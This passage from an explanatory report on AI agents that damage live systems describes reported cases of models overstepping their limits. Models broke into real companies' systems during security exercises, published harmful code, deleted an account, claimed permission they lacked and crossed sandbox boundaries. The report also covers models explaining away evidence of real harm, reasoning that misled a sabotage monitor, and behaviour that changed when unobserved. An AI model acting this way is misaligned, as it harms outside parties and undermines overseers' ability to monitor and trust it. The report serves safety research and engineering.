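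The evidence that these fixes caused the outages is more mixed. The first report relied on three unnamed people familiar with private talks in Congress. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team then told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), rated the original claim misleading because public explanations from the NSA, JPMorgan and the aviation regulator contradicted it. Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive publicly blamed real-time patching for the recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). This statement considerably strengthens the explanation for the banks, but not for every organisation on the list.

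The halt to flights seems to have had a different cause. According to *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026), the transport secretary said early investigations pointed to a contractor updating old equipment at a remote site. The regulator had recently introduced an AI system called SMART, but *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials traced the problem to ageing equipment, not SMART. Administration officials also described the outages as unconnected.

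Even where patches were to blame, an AI model could have found the flaw, advised on its urgency, written the fix, or installed it. Only an agent that installed a fix without knowing what depended on the system would be making the mistake in the storage case. None of these accounts describes an agent doing that. In them, AI is involved mainly at the start of the process, and people hurry through the rest.

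Missing context may still have mattered. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that a model can find a flaw without knowing what else a repair will break, and that the person approving the repair "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff did not always have time to test every update, because attackers could exploit the known flaws in the meantime. In terms of the four failures, staff could have looked up the dependencies but were short of time, and telling an agent more about users would not have changed that.

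Steinhauer also compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Rushing a patch may therefore have been reasonable even if it caused an outage, depending on how likely an attack was in the days that more testing would have taken.

### Comparing agents with people

People delete live databases too, and a person isolated the Optus firewall in 2025. Amazon's argument that a manual change could have caused the same outage depends on how often people and agents make such errors. People can make almost any mistake an agent makes, but that doesn't show that they make it as often.

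A fair comparison requires knowing how many changes each group made and how many of them went wrong. The changes also have to be similar. The following company records are hypothetical.

| Type of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9 outages in 9,000 changes (0.10%) | 1 outage in 2,000 changes (0.05%) |
| Risky | 15 outages in 1,000 changes (1.5%) | 10 outages in 1,000 changes (1.0%) |
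| All changes | 24 outages in 10,000 changes (0.24%) | 11 outages in 3,000 changes (0.37%) |

Agents caused more than twice as many outages as people did. Their overall outage rate was lower, but only because 90% of their changes were routine, compared with two-thirds of people's. On both routine and risky changes, agents had the higher outage rate. A newspaper could truthfully report the number of outages and the company the overall rate, but an engineer deciding whether to give an agent a risky change would need the rates for risky changes.

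This example also has too few outages to support firm conclusions. If the true failure rates for routine changes were 0.2% for agents and 0.1% for people, a company would need roughly 23,500 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable changes made by people, and they will have fewer as agents take over the work.

A comparison of outages caused by people and by agents would need both groups to have similar permissions and checks. If colleagues review people's changes but not agents', the comparison measures the effect of review as much as the agents' performance. It should also weigh outages by the harm they cause, since one lost database can matter more than 20 brief interruptions.

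Agents' errors may also be reported more often than people's. A developer who accidentally deletes a table may restore it quietly, but if an agent deletes it, the developer can report a fault in the product. GitHub has issue pages for coding agents, but no equivalent for mistakes made by the developers who use them. Automatic records of every failed change would be less biased than voluntary reports.

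Finally, the company has to decide how to classify errors made by a person and an agent working together. If an engineer follows advice that an agent took from an old wiki, the resulting error could count as human, AI or both. The company should settle that rule before looking at the results, because people who choose a definition afterwards can often determine the result, as the disputes over Amazon and the November outages show. It should probably also keep a separate category for joint work.

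## Does knowing the stakes change what an agent does?

When an agent deletes something people need, the people running it usually respond by giving the next agent more information. In the storage case, an engineer might write a note explaining that the ordering service reads "orders-old" at each restart and that 40,000 customers order through it. The note will protect the volume only if three assumptions are true.

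1. Recognition: the agent notices the note and connects it with the volume it is about to delete.
2. Weighing: the agent gives the note the weight it deserves, even though the note gets in the way of the task.
3. Action: if the note makes the deletion look dangerous, the agent does something else.

All three usually hold for a conscientious engineer, but they can fail separately. To find out which one failed, a researcher has to supply the missing piece and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this in 2026, after several of its models attacked real organisations during security tests.

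### Anthropic's two accounts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises built by Irregular. These were the same kind of exercise as in the case OpenAI reported, and had the same flaw: the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and deleted a user's account. An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down.

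In its July account, Anthropic stressed the models' false belief that whatever they found was part of the exercise, which they arguably had good reason to think. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The research model also stopped once it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took as tentative evidence that more advanced models respond better.

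A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as problems with the models themselves. Anthropic set out the evidence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. By then it had concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread signs that they were on the real internet, and that they would risk harm to finish a narrow task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written.

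One accurate sentence about the internet connection would probably have prevented the attacks if a false belief was their only cause. But if the models were also interpreting the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, they might have explained away further information too.

### Resampling an edited transcript

Resampling means running a model again from a chosen point in a saved transcript. Anthropic used it roughly as follows.

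1. Researchers cut the transcript just before an action they want to explain.
2. They change one thing, such as adding a sign that the system is real.
3. The model continues from the cut many times, because its output varies from run to run. If a continuation needs the result of a command, another Claude model makes one up.
4. An AI grader records how often the model takes the action, and the researchers compare this with the rate for the unedited transcript.

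In the storage case, a researcher could cut the transcript just before the deletion and run the agent from that point 100 times with the line from the start-up script inserted and 100 times without it. If the agent deleted the volume about 60 times in each set, the line had no detectable effect. With only 100 runs in each set, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

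The method doesn't depend on the model's own explanation of its behaviour. Its main weakness is that everything before the cut stays in place, including the steps the model had already taken toward the harmful action, so the results describe a model that has already started toward that action.

### How Mythos 5 weighed the evidence

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of a real system only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of a simulation for 72% of actions and did not address the question for the other 27%.

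The model could therefore recognise the evidence when it had nothing else to consider. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the separate instances were answering a direct question and the original was not. The separate instances also hadn't read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

However, that statement can't justify the conclusion for long. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% chance that its surroundings are real, and each output it sees is four times as likely if they are real as if they are simulated. The chance rises to about 4% after one output and, if the outputs are independent, to about 91% after five. Mythos 5 saw hundreds of outputs. Those from a single elaborate simulation would not be independent, so the chance would rise more slowly, but that is a reason to test the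 surroundings. Anthropic found that the model never did so systematically.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the harmful code, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the code at around action 1,400. The program running the model shortened the conversation twice during the run, and the share rose back to about 40% after the second time. One plausible explanation is that the model's earlier text reinforced its conclusion that its actions would not affect real systems, so losing some of that text made its answers more accurate.

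When the model admitted a chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and wrote that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7% of cases. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

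Anthropic also compared the model's text with its internal activity, using a tool that describes that activity in words. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool's descriptions can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

The reasoning also misled another AI system, a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the run's actions when it could read what Mythos 5 had written, and about 50% when it could see only the user's messages, the commands and their results.

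### Stated doubt and unchanged actions

The experiments described so far mostly concern how models weigh evidence. To test whether taking the evidence seriously changes what a model does, Anthropic had to get the model to take it seriously and then observe its actions.

The researchers resampled from two points, one where Mythos 5 was exploring what it could reach and another where it was about to commit to its plan. At each point they added realistic signs of a live system, such as details of genuine security certificates. Adding them at the later point raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. In one run it wrote that it was looking at either the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless."

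The model mentioned the possibility in 88% of runs, but the probability it gave may have been low. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less and continued.

Even based on those figures, the agent should have stopped. In the storage example, deleting the volume immediately was a bad choice if there was more than a 0.15% chance that something needed it. The figures for an attack on a stranger's system would be different, but passing an exercise is worth very little compared with the harm such an attack could do. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what the agent acknowledged and what it did in the UK AI Security Institute's case.

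An unambiguous statement had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line saying that the system was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the code by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

The model was also more likely to stop when an instruction was recent. In another test, the researchers inserted a user message stating that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% after one turn of its own activity, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

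The model still had the reminder in its context three turns later but overrode it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely, and suspects that a model gains momentum from its own recent actions. An agent in a live system may take hundreds of steps after reading its instructions. These runs began with the model already close to a harmful action, though, so they don't show that every instruction loses its effect within three turns.

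### The research model and a permitted way out

After its target disappeared, the research model investigated whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on the question, ran tests, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet.

Some of the evidence did suggest that the system wasn't real, such as a reply that arrived implausibly fast. But when a separate instance judged each piece of evidence on its own, it counted 66% of the pieces as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the researchers reran this stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

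The model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, which the July account had treated as encouraging. When Anthropic resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its choices were closely linked from one step to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

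The researchers then wrote the opening words of the model's next piece of reasoning themselves. The model stopped every time when those words stated that the target was real, 14% of the time when they were neutral, and never when they stated that the internet was simulated. The research model reliably took the right action when it was given the right conclusion and did not have to weigh the question, but it rarely reached that conclusion unaided.

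Its answers to a hypothetical question were much less useful. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, it wrote in 225 of 300 responses that it would not. It then continued anyway in 210 of those 225, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Giving the model a legitimate way to give up worked better. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if it explained why a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When they resampled from the point where the target went down, the model gave up within four turns in every run. When they resampled from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs.

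A fourth incident, which Anthropic missed in July and found when it checked more transcripts, shows why an agent's way to abandon a task has to work. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. The model then continued and broke into a real outsider's system. An agent told to cut a storage bill is in a similar position if its program accepts only "volume deleted" as a finished job.

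### Opus 4.7 and permission

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the company was real, it correctly said yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said it had permission, reasoning that it could reach the site from the exercise and that the names matched. In its reasoning during reruns, it asked who owned the site or who had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

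The researchers added different kinds of information and measured how often the model still acted against the site. The last column covers changing data, scanning the site and trying to get around its login controls.

| Information added | Any action | Changes, scans or bypass attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
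| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since Opus 4.7 had already accepted that, but information about permission made a large difference. Of the five questions an agent should answer before a consequential action, Opus 4.7 knew that the system was live but never checked whether it was in scope. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had no permission for a real company's live system.

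For tests like these, Anthropic now advises partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the set-up. The instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the environment and leaves it connected to the internet. A claim that there is no internet access becomes false in that case, and a model can then use it as evidence that everything it sees is simulated.

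### Limits of these experiments

The models had instructions to attack something, which gave them a reason to treat obstacles as puzzles. An agent cutting a storage bill has much less reason to do that. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

There were also very few incidents. Anthropic studied three in depth, each with a different model, so it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the exercise. The resampled runs often used tool results invented by another model, and AI graders scored nearly everything. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. It was also assessing its own models, although it agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation.

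How often newer models decline to go ahead depends heavily on the situation. When rerun from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. At the point where the research model began to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time.

Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a full simulation, so that models started from the beginning. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it treated some part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. This time the models were right, so the test can't show what they would have done to real people. The problem is probably growing. In November, the blogger cheema noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company had found signs that awareness of being tested shaped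 Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had published little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

### Reckless actions in ordinary work

Anthropic calls it "recklessness" when a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety limits. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives an example from ordinary work, in which a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is correct, explaining the rules more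 clearly would not have helped much.

After the incidents, Anthropic tested models on tasks in software engineering, data and machine-learning work, and running live services. The models could not complete the tasks without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox, the walled-off environment they had to stay in. The table compares the results with those from the rebuilt security exercise.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to cross the boundary in ordinary work |
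|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the security exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 in ordinary work, so the behaviour occurs outside security tests and in more than one model. Newer models did much better on ordinary tasks. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so none of these figures measures how often it occurs in normal use.

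Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes evidence from real use inside the company. Monitors caught the model working around safety controls or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. A completion is a single response, and one job can take hundreds. If these cases were spread evenly, a job with 300 completions would have up to a 3% chance of containing one. However, they are probably concentrated in a few difficult jobs, and the monitors may have missed some.

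OpenAI also tests whether its models avoid destructive actions. *GPT-5.5* (2026), a set of independent notes on that model's launch, lists its score as 0.90, up from 0.86. If the score is the share of tests passed, the model still failed one in ten. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted, so they probably don't describe agents working on live systems.

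Academic researchers have built several tests in which the user asks for something harmless. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to check whether an agent's commands go beyond the task. These rules are consistent, but they can find only the kinds of mistake their designers described in advance. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) takes existing coding tasks and makes the request vaguer or gives the agent more control. Two automatic tests then check whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused harm. The benchmark counts the cases where both happened, which a company that checked only for completed work would record as successes.

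An agent that refused every task would never appear in that count. It would also get a perfect score in Anthropic's sandbox test, where stopping was always correct. A test of judgement needs pairs of tasks that look alike but require different actions. In the storage case, the start-up script would name "orders-old" in one version and not in the other. To pass, the agent would have to keep the volume in the first version and delete it in the second. An agent that always or never deleted the volume would score 50%.

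*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives clearer evidence on whether caution makes agents worse at their tasks. It covers code edits, file operations and interactions with the wider system, with about 7,400 samples from 115 real code repositories. A package of guidelines and purpose-built tools cut average misbehaviour by 52% in the best case, without reducing task performance. At least in these tasks, much of the misbehaviour had not been helping the agents finish their work. Because the package combined guidelines with tools, the result doesn't show that guidelines alone would have been enough.

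### Training agents to stop

Developers can also try to change how much weight a model gives to foreseen harm. Anthropic does this by making an ordinary training task impossible for a legitimate reason, then rewarding the model only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone.

Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The company trained one version of the model with the tasks and another without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

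Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they did much to cause laziness. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained that copy on a wider range of these tasks. An AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was about 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy with the extra tasks. The lower score is encouraging, but it measures reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios and doesn't guarantee a similar fall in harmful actions.

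Some teams switch off approvals because needless questions annoy them. The original decision shows that the same annoyance can shape a model before its release. An agent that lost reward for asking unnecessary questions might be less likely to ask about "orders-old", although Anthropic hasn't tested the effect of that penalty separately.

Training can also make agents more reckless. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the website was fake. It was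 right about the website, but the habit is dangerous in an agent that can't reliably tell when a website is real.

### The weakest premise

The best-supported finding is that models can recognize the stakes. Models that saw the evidence piece by piece mostly identified it correctly. They failed mainly on questions they never raised, as when Opus 4.7 did not raise the question of permission, and asking directly was enough to correct this.

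There is a good case that the weakest premise is that agents weigh evidence fairly, since both Mythos 5 and the research model read evidence in a way that let them continue. The research model stopped every time its reasoning contained the right conclusion, which suggests that it would act well if it weighed evidence fairly. Mythos 5, however, went ahead about as often when it had written that its target might be real as when it had not. It may have put the chance at only a few per cent, but a model that accepts even a small chance of seriously harming strangers for the sake of an exercise has failed to act on what it knows.

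The premise about action is therefore the weakest when the agent's evidence is ambiguous. In live systems it usually is, because notes go out of date and nobody is certain what an old volume is for. Failures in ordinary work also support this, though less conclusively. The model that ended every user's jobs had been warned to be careful, and breaking an explicit instruction was the most common failure that Al Hasan and Biswas found. If Mythos 5's behaviour carried over to the storage case, an agent that read a note saying "orders-old" might still be in use could mention the risk and delete the volume anyway. An instruction not to delete it, placed immediately before the command, would be much more likely to stop the agent.

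## Ways to tell agents about users, dependencies and costs

Agents tend to give more weight to what they have just read, so a company has to decide when to give them information as well as what to include. The company that owns "orders-old" has five main options.

| Method | What it could supply about "orders-old" | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions in a project | The ordering service reads the volume at each restart | Usually at the start of a session |
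| Service catalogue or live dependency graph | Which services rely on the volume and who owns them | When the agent looks it up |
| Status tools | Whether there is a change freeze or an incident | When the agent asks |
| Label on a tool | The delete command destroys data | When the program loads its tools |
| Dry run | What the command would delete | Just before the command |

### Written instructions

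Many software projects contain a text file of instructions for agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes where things are, how to test the code and what the agent must not do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found that some also load instruction files from a subfolder, but only when they open something in it. If the warning about "orders-old" is in the ordering service's folder, an agent that works only on the storage bill may never see it.

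Agents mostly follow these files. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four combinations of agent and model the same coding tasks with and without them. The files raised costs by more than 20% on average without significantly changing how many tasks the agents completed. General overviews of a project did not help. The study measured whether code passed its tests, so it doesn't show whether a warning prevents damage. It suggests leaving out what an agent can easily find for itself, but that wouldn't exclude the line about "orders-old", because the information in it is hard to find elsewhere.

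The files are more accurate about where things are than about how the code is designed. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about the locations of files and folders and estimated that only 2.2% were wrong. They also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Often the rule described a design the team wanted but didn't have. Similarly, a line saying that nothing uses the old volumes could describe a plan rather than the current state.

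Other instructions start out correct but go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) calls these stale instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file.

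Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu told agents, in one added sentence, to follow the existing code if it conflicted with the documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

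That sentence worked because the file was always the outdated source in the tests. It could do harm in the storage case, where the file correctly warns that the ordering service needs the volume but the cloud account shows no server attached. An agent that always trusted the live system over the documentation would delete the volume. Before a destructive action, a safer rule is to believe whichever source reports a dependency until someone settles the disagreement, though the company would keep paying for some unused volumes.

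### Catalogues and dependency graphs

A service catalogue lists a company's services, their owners and usually what each one depends on. People maintain much of it by hand, while a live dependency graph gets its links from the running systems.

*Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, a slide deck by Amazon engineer Theofilos Papapanagiotou, recommends that people and agents use the same tools to look up dependencies, owners, recent deployments, tickets and logs. Sharing the tools should help keep the records accurate, because an engineer who finds the wrong owner listed has a reason to correct it. The slides propose a summary card, assembled within 30 seconds of an alert, showing the service, its owner and its latest changes. They present this as a goal and don't report whether it made agents safer.

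A catalogue can be incomplete or out of date. Many catalogues list services but not individual storage volumes, so a search for the volume "orders-old" would return nothing, and an agent could conclude that nobody owns it. The search should instead return a message saying that the catalogue doesn't cover volumes. An entry can also name an owner who has left the company, leaving the agent with nobody to ask.

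### Freezes, approvals and system health

Engineers often pick up temporary facts without looking for them, such as a change freeze announced in a message or a database move a colleague mentions at lunch. Pan points out in *The Agent That Scheduled Itself Into the Maintenance Window* that an agent gets none of these facts unless somebody puts them in a prompt or a tool.

Pan recommends four tools for an agent to consult before a destructive action. One lists current and upcoming freezes, including what they cover and who authorised them. The others report open incidents, the health of the company's systems and suppliers, and whether a change has the approvals it needs. A freeze can begin after the agent has started work, so putting the same facts in the starting prompt would be simpler, but they could become outdated.

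These tools depend on people entering information into them. If a manager announces a freeze only in a chat channel, the calendar will show no freeze and the agent will have no reason to doubt it. The agent also has to check at the right time. If it checks at 4:50 pm and a freeze begins at 5, the answer will be out of date for a deletion at 5:10.

### Google's risk evaluation and alert context

Google's system assesses the risk of each action an agent proposes, based on ongoing deployments, the error budget, active incidents and the time of day. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, if the risk looks too high for the agent to act alone, the system sends the proposal to an engineer.

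The deletion of "orders-old" shows why each of these matters. If the ordering service is deployed tonight, it will restart, and an outage that might have been six weeks away will happen within hours. If the shop has used up most of its error budget, even a short outage would make it miss its reliability target. Engineers handling another incident might restart the ordering service as part of a repair and find that it won't start. Time of day is a less reliable guide here. Deleting the volume at 3 am, when few customers are shopping, is no safer if the next restart is at noon.

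Google's AI Alert system, which gathers context before an engineer sees an alert, also looks for similar past incidents and links its findings to the original data so that the engineer can check them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report results for two related tools:

- **Incident Hypothesis** suggests one likely cause and ways to verify it. In randomised comparisons, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%.
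- **Investigation Dashboards** run specialised checks, of which there are more than a hundred, and put the most relevant evidence on one page. They cut the average time by roughly 44% for the incidents they support.

These reductions would shorten a one-hour mitigation to 54 minutes in the first case and about 34 minutes in the second. The first figure is more convincing because Google describes how it made the comparison. The second covers only supported incidents, which may be easier to diagnose than the rest.

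Both figures measure how much the tools help human responders. They don't show that an agent with the same information would act more safely, since an engineer can discard a wrong hypothesis before changing anything. Bilal and colleagues likewise found that research on operations agents offers fairly strong evidence for reading and diagnosis but much less for making changes.

### Labels on destructive tools

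The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A server offers the tools. The host, which is the application the user works in, runs the model and passes its requests to the server. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own account, describes four optional labels that a server can attach to a tool.

| Label | What it indicates | Assumption if missing |
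|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | It may change things |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | They may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating it may have further effects |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | It does |

The defaults are cautious, so a host that followed them would treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, but most hosts don't follow them. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building them. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to how the program handled an ordinary request. Some asked the user before every call, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default.

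Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step. Some server developers leave it out because they expect the host to request confirmation.

Many tools also have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random, got 195 of them running and found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools on those servers had no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on servers that agents reach over the internet. They found that 26% had no labels, but the figure was 47% without one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools and labelled them all. Of all the tools, 3.1% were explicitly marked as destructive, though many of the rest only read data.

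The labels would matter a lot more if hosts followed the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found that the application didn't enforce approval in 60.7% of the pairs. That would fall to 5.4% if the applications asked for approval before using any tool that wasn't labelled read-only or non-destructive. But users would then get approval requests in 82.6% of the tested pairs involving harmless tools, up from 32.5%.

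Even a correct label describes only the tool and not its target. A delete command is labelled destructive whether the agent uses it on a scratch volume or on "orders-old". The label can prompt an agent to look up who depends on the volume, but it doesn't include that information. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the four labels also can't indicate whether an action can be undone or previewed.

### Dry runs

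Google requires any system that agents use to offer a dry run, which reports what an action would do without doing it. The agent, the safety software and any human reviewer can then see the result before anything changes.

A dry run is good at catching mistakes about the target but may miss mistakes about what depends on it. If a command meant for one volume would delete twelve, the report will list all twelve. For "orders-old", a basic dry run would report that the command deletes one volume, that no server is attached to it and that the company will save $300. All of this is true and makes the deletion look safe. The report would mention the ordering service only if it also drew on a dependency graph.

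Conditions can also change between the dry run and the real command, for example if someone attaches the volume to a server. A good tool would check that the volume is still in the state the dry run reported and stop if it isn't. Somebody also has to read the report. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, but that didn't protect the course platform's database, because Grigorev hadn't reviewed the plan.

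### Scoring the risk of a code change

Some companies predict whether a change will cause an incident by comparing it with past changes. Meta's Diff Risk Score is a prominent example (a diff is a proposed code change). *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, explains how the score works.

1. Meta takes a language model that it has trained on code and on past diffs.
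2. It trains the model further on diffs labelled 1 if they were risky and 0 if they weren't.
3. For a new diff, the model predicts whether the label should be 0 or 1.
4. The probability it gives to 1 becomes the risk score.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 50 of them would cause incidents. A score with those rates would flag 1,000 changes, including 30 of the 50. A flagged change would have a 3% chance of causing an incident, compared with about 0.2% for the others. The score would be useful for deciding where to look more carefully, but 970 of the flagged changes would be harmless and 20 incidents would come from changes it did not flag.

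Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes. During one major event in 2024, it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on live services (Meta, 2025). It now also uses the score to help decide which AI-written changes can go live without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that changes that pass this process cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the process selects low-risk changes, so much of that difference would probably exist even if the automated review caught nothing.

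Experimental evidence suggests that showing people a risk score changes what they do. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 of Meta's riskiest diffs, some authors got an extra reviewer and a warning they could bypass. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, with almost no increase in review time. The trial measured risk scores rather than incidents, and it doesn't show how an agent would respond to the same warning.

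A general-purpose language model may not be a good substitute for a model trained to score the risk of changes. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. Their best trained model, which used measurements such as code complexity, caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the code, the same measurements and six examples, caught 78%, but only 16% of its flags were correct. The trained model raised about nine false alarms, and Claude raised more than 600. Newer language models may do better.

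Risk scores would be of limited help with "orders-old". Deleting a volume through a cloud provider's controls isn't a code change, and Meta's models for changes to settings were still at an early stage in 2025. If the company defines its storage in code, the deletion might remove only a few simple lines. Kurup and colleagues found that complexity was a much better predictor than the amount of code changed, so such a change could easily get a low score. The scores also estimate only how likely an incident is, and a company needs to know its cost as well to work out the expected loss.

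### Predicting what an action will do

Other systems try to predict the consequences of a specific action. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes one that copies the affected parts of a system into an isolated replica, called a digital twin, and tests repairs there before anyone applies them to the live system.

GuardedAct, which *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes, also simulates each repair in a replica and then gives it a blast-radius score:

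score = Σ w(s) × p(s)

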